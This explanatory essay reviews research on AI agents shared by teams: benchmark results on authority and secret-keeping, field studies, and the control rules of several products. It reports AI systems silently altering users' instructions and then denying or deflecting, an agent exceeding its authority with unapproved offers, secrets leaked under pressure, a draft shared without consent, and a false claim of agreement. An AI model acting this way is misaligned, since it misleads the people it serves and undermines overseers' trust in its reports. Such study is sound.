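The F₁ score rightly penalises a model for ignoring harmless requests, but it can penalise a serious mistake too lightly. Suppose Chloe has the most authority and forbids a release before Monday. Ana asks for a release tonight and a summary for her customer, and Ben asks for a list of failing tests. Three of the four instructions are valid. A model that accepts only Chloe's scores 2 × 1 / (1 + 3) = 0.50. A model that accepts all four, including the forbidden release, scores 2 × 3 / (4 + 3) = 0.86.

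**Access control.** The model guards a secret, such as a password, and has a list of people who may see it. Others try to get it, sometimes by claiming to have permission, applying pressure or playing a role. The privacy score is the share of unauthorised people who don't get access. The utility score is the share of authorised people who receive the full information, so an incomplete answer counts as a failure.

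**Meeting scheduling.** The model has to find a time that suits everyone who must attend. In half of the 216 cases, people state their availability at the start, while in the rest the model has to ask for some of it.

These are the results for six of the models, in percent:

| Model | Choosing instructions (F₁) | Carrying them out | Privacy | Utility | Meetings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | **80.1** |
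| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | **97.3** | **93.4** | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1 | 82.5 | **100.0** | 61.2 | 59.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.8 | 29.8 | 82.2 | 59.2 | 23.0 |

The best models score far higher than older ones, but scores within a family don't always rise with each release. GPT-5.1 scored 94.5 on choosing instructions, GPT-5.2 scored 57.1, and GPT-5.4 scored 74.4. GPT-5.6-Sol later scored higher than all three. GPT-5.2 found the complete set of compatible instructions in 11% of cases. A team that switches to a newer model therefore can't assume it will handle their requests better.

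### What happens when requests conflict

Nearly every model carried out instructions less accurately when people's requests conflicted. GPT-5.6-Sol's accuracy fell from 94.2% to 86.8%, Qwen3.5-397B's from 92.4% to 82.0% and GLM-5.3's from 94.2% to 91.2%.

The disagreement may not explain the whole drop, since the conflicting cases could also contain harder requests. To check this, Yang and colleagues gave four models only the requests of the people with the most authority, one at a time. Qwen3-30B improved by 11 points and GPT-4o-mini by 6. GPT-5.2 did about as well as before, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did 7 points worse. The difficulty for those last two models doesn't seem to have come from the other people's messages.

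Clearer rules didn't reliably help either. When the researchers added a register of everyone's identity and authority, with a procedure for resolving conflicts, Qwen3-30B's score rose by 7 points and Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell by 6. The changes for the other two models were small enough to be due to chance. Writing down who decides is still worthwhile, because otherwise the agent has to guess, but a team should test whether its agent follows the rule.

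Job titles can also mislead a model about authority. In one variant, the models were told that authority came from owning the task rather than from job title, and the person with the most authority had the most junior title. Three of the four models were unaffected. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell from 70.3% to 63.6%, which suggests that it partly relied on seniority. In the Friday story, a model that did this might underestimate the authority of Dev, the contractor in charge of weekend releases.

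### Keeping secrets without becoming useless

GPT-5.6-Sol almost never revealed the secret to unauthorised people, with a privacy score of 99.9, but it gave authorised people what they were entitled to only 60.4% of the time. Claude Sonnet 5 did so 84.1% of the time, but its privacy score was lower, at 91.1. A model can get a perfect privacy score by refusing everyone, so neither number means much alone. GLM-5.3 scored above 90 on both measures, which shows that the trade-off isn't inevitable.

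Privacy also tended to get worse during a conversation. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 to 91.1 over ten rounds. In one transcript, Claude 3.5 Haiku revealed a secret session ID while still saying that access to the vault was forbidden. It seems to have treated the rule as covering the vault but not the information inside. A team that tests its agent with a single question could easily miss a leak that appears only after several attempts.

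Yang and colleagues reran some of the conversations with only one person speaking to the agent. All four models they tested then served authorised people better, and GPT-5.2's utility score rose from 60.3 to 99.5. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also leaked less. But the other three leaked more when they were alone with the attacker, and GPT-5.2 went from no leaks to leaking in 32% of cases. The researchers think the presence of legitimate users had helped keep those models following the policy. So moving sensitive requests into private chats might protect or expose a team's secrets, depending on the model.

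### Scheduling is still the hardest task

GLM-5.3 had the best scheduling result but failed in about a fifth of cases. It succeeded in 85.2% of cases when everyone stated their availability at the start and 75.0% when it had to collect this information. In one case where Llama 3 70B failed, a participant called Rupert said he could meet on Wednesday only at 11:00 or 14:00, but the model wrote that everyone had agreed on 10:30 and thanked them for being flexible.

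In a control experiment with the same participants and constraints, a single organiser spoke for everyone, and success rose by 15 to 32 points for all four models. The models therefore had more trouble keeping track of separate people who each revealed part of the calendar puzzle than solving the puzzle itself. Success also fell as groups grew from two people towards twenty.

A team could appoint one person to speak for the rest, as in the control. But somebody would then have to collect everyone's answers, which is much of the work the agent was supposed to take over.

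The exact success rates deserve some caution because a language model played the participants. With a weaker model in that role, success fell by 3 to 28 points. People who reviewed 30 scheduling cases and 30 access-control cases mostly found them plausible, with an average rating of 4.18 out of 5.

### When nobody states the order of authority

The main limit of Muses-Bench is that its prompts specify whose instructions come first. In the instruction-following part, models are told they "MUST prioritize the instruction from the user with the HIGHER authority", and each person's authority is given as a number. The access-control task includes a list of authorised people, and the meeting task specifies whose attendance is required. Yang and colleagues describe their fixed hierarchy as a parameter of the benchmark rather than a recommendation, and say that real authority should come from an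 explicit policy that people can inspect and contest.

The benchmark therefore tests whether models follow a stated policy, not whether they can decide whose expectation should count when no policy is given. A model could score 97 on choosing instructions and still follow Ana on Friday because she wrote most recently or most often.

The benchmark also concerns what people ask for, but Chloe hasn't asked for anything. She has gone to the mountains because of what she thinks the agent will do, and an agent that handles every explicit instruction perfectly could still leave her without cover.

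Other tests come closer to the Friday problem. In Du's experiment, nobody had ranked the two users, although the prompt included their ratings. CoworkerBench is more like a real workplace, but it still has rules somewhere about who must approve what. A more direct test would give a model the same conflicting requests with and without an order of authority. Without one, it would score whether the model asks who decides, tells people that they disagree, or picks a side without saying so.

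Earlier research on assistants for several people mostly avoided this problem by having the assistant serve one person at a time. In PeopleJoin, a 2025 benchmark by Jhamtani and colleagues, an agent answers one user's request by contacting teammates who have the information it needs. The teammates don't have competing goals, and Yang and colleagues point out that such an agent still has a single principal.

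An assistant that remembers its users also has to decide whose memories to use for whom. Collaborative Memory, a 2025 system by Rezazadeh and colleagues, separates private from shared memories and lets access change over time. Also in 2025, Saha and colleagues studied how to train a model to take account of each user's access rights. These systems could help keep Chloe's medical reasons out of an answer to Ana, but access rights don't determine whose wishes the assistant follows about the release.

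### Newer models and silent changes

The newest models in Muses-Bench include GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, and companies have released stronger ones since. In CoworkerBench, GPT-6.2 Astra made unapproved offers to the advertiser, which suggests that stronger models can still exceed their authority.

AlShikh (2026), in *I Know Better Than You*, tested a related failure in 15 models, including several from late 2026. Each model received 145 clear and lawful business requests, such as drafting agreed payment terms or writing a personnel policy. AlShikh counted how often it weakened or changed the instructions without saying so:

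| Model | Requests silently changed |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 42.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 29.7% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 13.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 12.4% |
| Average of the 13 models other than Claude | 5.8% |

The models worked with only one user at a time, so these figures don't show how they would treat a disagreement between users. Some of the changes may have been improvements, but the study faults the models for making them without telling the user. It accepts suggested changes as long as the model keeps them separate from the draft.

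That fault would do more damage on a team. Suppose the team has put Chloe in charge of releases, and she tells the agent to write a policy that bans them at weekends. The agent adds an exception for urgent fixes without mentioning it. Ana reads the policy and promises her customer a fix on Saturday. Chloe expects no weekend releases, so she leaves her laptop at home. Both have good reason for what they expect, and the agent has caused the conflict.

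Asking the agent afterwards would often reveal what had happened. When AlShikh challenged the Claude models about 65 of their changes, they admitted to substituting their own judgement in 75.4% of cases. In another 20.0%, they deflected the question, denied the change or kept their caveats.

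## Shared assistants in working teams

Unlike most simulated colleagues in benchmarks, people on real teams often don't say what they want, and some would rather not have the agent there at all. There is less evidence about real teams, and much of it comes from interviews.

### Team Agent

Qadri and colleagues at Google studied Team Agent, an assistant that joined more than 20 teams at one large technology company. Over five months, the teams' conversations with the agent ran to more than 41,000 turns, over 11,000 of them from the agent. It scheduled meetings, filed bug reports, summarised discussions and answered questions. It also did many things nobody had asked for, such as turning a chat into a new document or telling someone privately that their tone was off. Its developers gave it a friendly manner and its own account, so teams could give it access much as they would a new colleague.

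The developers tried to keep members in control in several ways:

- Every member signed a consent form before the agent joined their team.
- An administrator on each team chose which folders and documents the agent could open by default, and members could adjust its access to files.
- A team could list the people whom the agent was free to message first.
- The agent couldn't draw on private chats when it wrote in the group chat.
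- Anyone could hide a message, document or bug report from it with the tag #NoAgent.

In June and July 2026, three researchers who hadn't worked on the agent interviewed 17 people from 11 of the teams for about 45 minutes each. They deliberately chose both fans and critics, which is a good way to find out what kinds of trouble occur but can't show how common each kind is. The findings rest on what people remembered and chose to tell. The interviewees worked at a company whose staff like trying new AI. The agent had as much initiative as its developers could give it, so a quieter one might annoy people less. At least five teams had only one interviewee, so some of the contrasts below may be between people who never shared an agent.

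### No shared picture of the agent

One team gave the agent a name and female pronouns. A member of another team said Team Agent wasn't a teammate because it wasn't human. Others compared it to a puppy, a talkative intern and a failing apprentice. Participants also wanted different behavior from it. One wanted an impersonal tool that didn't joke or react with emojis, while another trusted the agent more because it was sociable. One wanted it to challenge people when they were wrong, but another reported that some colleagues disliked taking direction from an agent at all.

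People also reacted very differently to similar behavior by the agent. An engineering lead told the agent in front of the team to stop talking, and it replied privately that it would have preferred to hear this in private. The lead was impressed and showed everyone the message, and a colleague concluded that the agent "has a feeling". Another time, the agent privately objected to the language of a sarcastic joke, and a participant was "freaked" out. Another person felt obliged to sound positive all the time in case the agent complained.

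The team can settle some of these differences person by person. For example, the agent can give Ana feedback on her messages and leave Chloe alone. But it can't be both chatty and silent in the same group chat, or both release a fix and hold it.

The participant who compared the agent to an intern with nine people giving orders also complained that when you asked it to respond less, it agreed, but you couldn't tell where in its memory that changed anything. With a personal assistant, the only uncertainty is whether it will remember the request, but when nine people share one, the other eight also need to know whether it will now respond less to them too.

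### What the agent misread

One participant kept an unfinished poster in the team's folder. When a colleague asked how it was going, the participant said it was looking good and they couldn't wait to show everyone. The agent then posted the link. It had permission to open the file, and the conversation was about the poster, but most colleagues would have understood from the reply that the participant wasn't ready to share it. Under contextual integrity, the agent's access to the file didn't make it appropriate to pass it on. The agent should have asked the participant privately first, because asking would have taken seconds and sharing the draft couldn't be undone.

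The private messages caused a dispute about consent. One participant complained that, as far as they remembered, nobody on the team had agreed to receive them. The list of permitted recipients was meant to prevent this, but Qadri and colleagues point out that such a list depends on how an administrator sets it up and explains it. An agent can follow its settings and still break what a member regards as a promise. It could reduce the damage by explaining, at the start of its first message to each person, why it may write to them and how they can stop the messages.

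A more serious problem arose when people asked for help in a group chat and the agent responded, because their teammates then assumed that someone was dealing with the request. One participant called this a "bystander effect" and said that the agent wasn't actually helping. Another explained that colleagues use emoji reactions to show that they have seen or handled something, so a reaction from the agent can easily mislead them.

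Suppose Ana asks on Friday who can undo the release if it fails, and the agent reacts with a thumbs-up. Ben thinks cover is arranged and turns off his phone. The agent has caused a false prediction that Ben relies on, so it should correct it. It would have been better to reply, "I can't undo a release myself, so one of you needs to be available," which is clear even to someone who reads only that message.

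The agent also announced disagreements that didn't need its attention. During a lively discussion, it told people that one seemed to be talking about A and another about B, and offered to arrange a meeting, although they were happily discussing both. Another participant noticed that such an offer leaves colleagues awkwardly having to refuse a meeting neither of them wanted. This is a problem for an agent that discloses conflicts by default, and another reason to limit disclosure to expectations that someone has made plans around.

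The agent also confused people's roles. It tagged one team's vice president in 16 engineering bugs that the vice president had no part in fixing. If a team simply told such an agent to ask someone with authority, it might take every small question to the most senior person. The agent also left comments wherever two versions of a document differed, and it treated old or speculative notes as current policy. An old note that says "Friday releases are fine" could therefore mislead it.

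The assistant sometimes helped. It moved two people who were dominating a 1,500-person channel into a separate thread. It also found a design document that had been lost in the chat for a month, and a technical lead then approved the design.

Keeping private chats strictly separate also had a drawback. One participant wanted the agent to behave more like a good programme manager, who hears things in private and acts on them without repeating them. If Ana has mentioned her customer only in a private chat, an agent built like Team Agent can't use that on Friday to warn Ben in the group chat. But looser rules might make people say less. Some participants had already moved sensitive conversations, such as those about hiring, to chats without the agent, and one suspected that their team was using the shared chat less. If members did say less, the agent would lose much of its evidence about what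 they expect.

### Earned autonomy, codes of conduct and consent

Qadri and colleagues suggest that an agent should start with little freedom and gain more as it proves reliable. Several participants compared this to giving a junior employee easy tasks first. One team had restricted its agent to low-stakes work in internal chats, where members could correct its mistakes.

The idea is sensible, but a good record is weaker evidence than it looks. An agent that fails one release in ten still has a 12% chance of completing 20 in a row without a failure, and that chance only drops below 1% at 44 releases. Success at one kind of work is also weak evidence of success at another. One participant found the agent very good at debugging but bad at social norms, a combination that is unusual in people. The team should therefore extend the agent's freedom one kind of action at a time, since 40 good weekday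 releases don't show that it can judge when to avoid disturbing Chloe at the weekend.

On a team, someone also has to decide when the agent has earned more freedom. Ana may have watched most of its releases, while Chloe, who is responsible for the running system, has watched hardly any. Each new freedom also makes everyone's picture of the agent out of date. In March, Chloe could correctly believe that the agent never releases at weekends, but by June it may have done so well that it is allowed to. The agent would have to tell everyone about each new freedom before using it.

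A code of conduct would help with situations that come up often. One participant suggested company-wide rules with additions for each team. A rule such as "Ask the author before sharing a draft" would have protected the poster. Qadri and colleagues also want teams to agree on which actions and spaces to reserve for people, and organisations to decide who is responsible for an agent's actions. But rules about information are hard to write when, as one participant said, even engineers can't always tell what they may share outside the team. A team also needs a way to adopt the code, because members who disagree about emojis will also disagree about a rule on them.

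People tolerated more from an agent they had helped to choose, which is the argument for team consent. Members of one team that had long experimented with AI saw its failures as part of learning. A participant who felt that the agent had been "thrust upon us" resented most of what it did without being asked. The causation may partly run the other way, because people who like AI are probably more willing to bring it in.

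Everyone had also signed a consent form, and some still felt they had no say. A person who signs may agree to the agent joining the team without agreeing to let it comment on their jokes. It is also unclear what counts as "team consent" when two members want the agent and one doesn't, because a veto and a majority vote have the same drawbacks here as they do for stopping a release. It makes more sense to ask each person about things that affect only them, such as private messages, and to leave release decisions to whoever is responsible for them.

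### Two control rules in Claude Tag

A company that sells a shared agent has to decide who controls it before anyone uses it. Claude Tag, which is in public beta, has one rule for work that uses a channel's accounts and another for work that uses a member's own accounts.

Suppose Claude can use the release tool through the channel, and at six on Friday Ana asks it there to release the fix that night. Her request opens a thread, which under Anthropic's guide belongs to everyone in the channel. If Ben replies at seven that the fix should wait, he has as much power to steer the work as Ana does. The two could then keep overriding each other, as they could under a rule that the last message wins.

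Ben could press Stop instead. Claude then stops, keeps the context of the thread and posts a line saying that Ben stopped it. Showing the name should discourage people from stopping work out of spite, and it lets Ana know whom to talk to. But she can have Claude carry on by mentioning it again.

Some smaller features also affect what members know:

- Separate threads don't directly share their working state. If Ben starts his own thread instead of replying in Ana's, Claude could promise him a delay there while it prepares the release in hers. It can read the channel's history, so it may notice.
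- During longer tasks, Claude updates a checklist by editing a message, and Slack doesn't notify people of edits. Ben might miss a new line about the release.
- If Claude announces the release in another channel, replies to that announcement don't reach the original thread. Chloe could object there and change nothing.
- When Claude posts elsewhere from a thread, the post names whoever last addressed it in that thread. If that was Ben, the announcement would go out on his behalf, even if he had only asked a question.

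Claude also keeps notes for each channel, and it reads notes from public channels throughout the workspace. Anyone in a channel can correct or delete that channel's notes. This is useful when Claude has learned something false, but it makes the notes a poor place for rules about authority. If the team records that Chloe approves weekend releases, Ana can delete the entry. An administrator's standing instructions are safer, but a thread keeps the instructions it started with, so a rule added at seven won't apply to a thread Ana opened at six. The strongest protection is not to give the channel a release tool.

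The other rule applies when a task needs a tool from someone's personal account, such as their calendar. Suppose the release tool is connected only to Ana's account. Claude asks her before using it, in a prompt only she can see, then works with her permissions and records the work under her name. According to Anthropic's documentation on these personal connections, Claude then treats other people's messages as information about the task, not as instructions. If Ben writes that the failing test checks payments, Claude can take that into account and raise it with Ana. If he writes only "Wait", Claude isn't supposed to change course, and only Ana sees the Stop button.

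Ben's messages don't count as instructions because Ana has lent the agent her access and will have to answer for how it is used. If they did, Ben could use her account to do things that his own doesn't allow. The rule also helps against prompt injection, in which someone hides commands for the agent in a web page or document.

But for Chloe, the login has changed who can stop the release. Ben or anyone else in the channel could stop it for her if Claude used the channel's account, but only Ana can when it uses hers. Under that rule, both the Friday and the Saturday release went ahead in the earlier comparison. Giving only Ana that control is reasonable for her calendar, which is largely her own business, but a release affects the whole team. A team that uses Claude Tag should therefore keep tools with shared effects on the channel's accounts, or require separate approval inside the release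 tool.

### Team Bots and coding agents in Slack

SpaceXSI, which makes the Grok models, launched a different arrangement in September 2026. Its *Team Bots* (2026) describes one Bot that a whole team shares, although each person has private conversations with it. The Bot keeps separate memories for each person but uses shared skills. It can also join a Slack channel, where everyone sees its answers.

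Only a Team Bot's owner can change its setup, and changes reach everybody, according to Digital Matters' *What Are Grok Team Bots?* (2026). If Chloe owns the Bot, she can add an instruction that weekend releases need her approval, and Ana can't edit it. Ana could add that minor test failures don't matter if she were the owner instead. In practice, the owner may well be whoever set the Bot up first, but the team should choose the owner by responsibility. SpaceXSI follows this principle with its own Data Bot. According to Xu's *Giving every team a data scientist with Grok Bot* (2026), the company's data scientists maintain the skills that other teams use to analyse data.

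The private chats protect confidences, but they could again lead the agent to give Ana and Ben incompatible assurances. The owner can't read their conversations, and the cheaper of the two plans has no audit logs, according to Digital Matters, so on that plan it would be hard to find out on Monday what happened. When a connection requires a personal sign-in, the Bot uses the account of whoever is asking. A connection with a shared key gives everyone the same access, so Ana could order a release from her private chat even if her own account didn't allow it, unless the Bot's instructions prevented it.

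Later changes gave the Bots more initiative. SpaceXSI's *Introducing Grok Bot 1.0* (2026) says they can offer to take on unfinished work and bring people in when a decision needs their judgement. On Friday, the Bot would have to identify Chloe as the person to bring in. SpaceXSI's *Work with Grok Bot*, a guide to personal Bots, warns that "Stop now" doesn't undo what a Bot has already done. If the fix went out at eight, a message at five past would not reverse it.

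Coding agents have mostly worked privately for one person at a time. Slack Code, launched in August 2026, puts them into shared channels. *Slack wants to drag AI coding out of the terminal* (Nuñez, 2026) describes how an agent opens a channel for each project, where colleagues can follow its plan, review the code and redirect the agent. In a demonstration, a designer added a design file halfway through and the agent used it. Each agent session also has a status display and a stop button. When the work is finished, the agent archives the channel as a searchable record. Chloe could use such a record to learn about the March release, and Ana could see why it had gone ahead.

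A person still has to approve each merge, the step that adds new code to the team's shared version. This protects Chloe only if the right person approves. In the demonstration, the agent tagged the code's owner, who on Friday would presumably be Ben. He can judge the fix but may not know whether anyone is covering for Chloe. Jeff Wang of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, told Nuñez that merges might go through automatically within a year. On teams where a merge triggers a release, Chloe would then depend on someone watching the channel and pressing Stop in time.

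Here is what happens under each arrangement if Ana has asked for a release and Ben writes "Wait" at seven:

| Arrangement | Who can direct the work | Effect of Ben's message | What protects Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Tag with the channel's account | Anyone in the channel | An instruction, which Ana can reverse | Anyone watching can press Stop |
| Claude Tag with Ana's account | Ana | Information only | Ana's own judgement |
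| Team Bot in private chats | Each person in their own chat, within the owner's setup | None in Ana's chat | A rule, if the owner wrote one |
| Slack Code | Anyone in the project's channel | A request to change the work | The person who approves the merge |

Ben can affect the release in the first and last rows, but only if he happens to be looking at the right channel on a Friday evening. None of the rows ensures that anyone will ask Chloe.

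### Over weeks and years

Members might come to agree about a shared agent as they get used to it. Two longer studies are relevant, though neither tested this directly.

In *Out of sync*, Nixon, Choi and colleagues (2026) followed 17 student teams over five weeks. Each team chatted weekly for about ten minutes with an agent called Alex Ivy, which decided for itself when to speak. For nine teams, it questioned quick agreement and raised other points of view. For the other eight, it encouraged quiet members and wasn't allowed to propose solutions. Its role in each team stayed the same throughout, but it didn't remember earlier sessions.

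Students' ratings of how helpful the agent was followed what it did that week, and their trust in AI before the study didn't predict the ratings. People seem to respond to what they see, so an agent may be able to correct their picture of it through its behavior. But the ratings also rose when the agent wrote more, which is a bad incentive for an agent that should speak only when it has something new to say.

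Students rated the encouraging agent as less helpful in every session, and some called it a "yes-man" or an "annoying cheerleader". Yet teams with this agent rated their own collaboration lower than the other teams did at the start and higher at the end. The agent may have gradually drawn in quieter members. The teams may also have bonded over their shared irritation, which would fit the finding that those who found the agent least helpful improved most. With only 17 teams, Nixon and colleagues couldn't tell these explanations apart. Either way, a company that asked its staff about a shared agent after a week could get a misleading answer.

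The study is small, and the researchers changed the agent after the first session and analysed only four sessions. The agent also did nothing on the students' behalf, so nobody's plans depended on it. More importantly for the Friday team, all the students in a group saw the same messages, but Ana, Ben and Chloe see different parts of what their agent does. Experience could therefore confirm their incompatible mental models of it instead of correcting them.

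Xiao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Hasn't Fixed Teamwork, But It Shifted Collaborative Culture*, interviewed 15 members of a remote software organisation in early 2023 and 10 of them again two years later. In 2023 they hoped AI would coordinate their work, for example by flagging a project that was a week behind or a colleague who had stopped delivering. One had worked with a developer who did nothing for an entire block of work before anyone found out. They also feared surveillance, and one warned that a misread signal could get someone fired.

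By 2025 they used AI mainly to speed up their own coding, writing and documentation, and the old problems with communication and accountability remained. The tools were mostly personal assistants, and the large companies' agents for team chat arrived a year later, so this doesn't show that shared agents are bad at coordination. A personal assistant can help Ben repair a test faster, but it won't tell him what Ana has promised. Team Agent was closer to the coordinator people had imagined in 2023. It also raised the fear they had described, and one participant in that study compared it to Big Brother.

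Xiao and colleagues also found that efficiency had become a norm in the organisation. On a team like that, Ana's Friday release can easily look like the professional choice and Chloe's wish to wait can look like an obstacle, even if the team has never decided that speed matters more than having someone on call.
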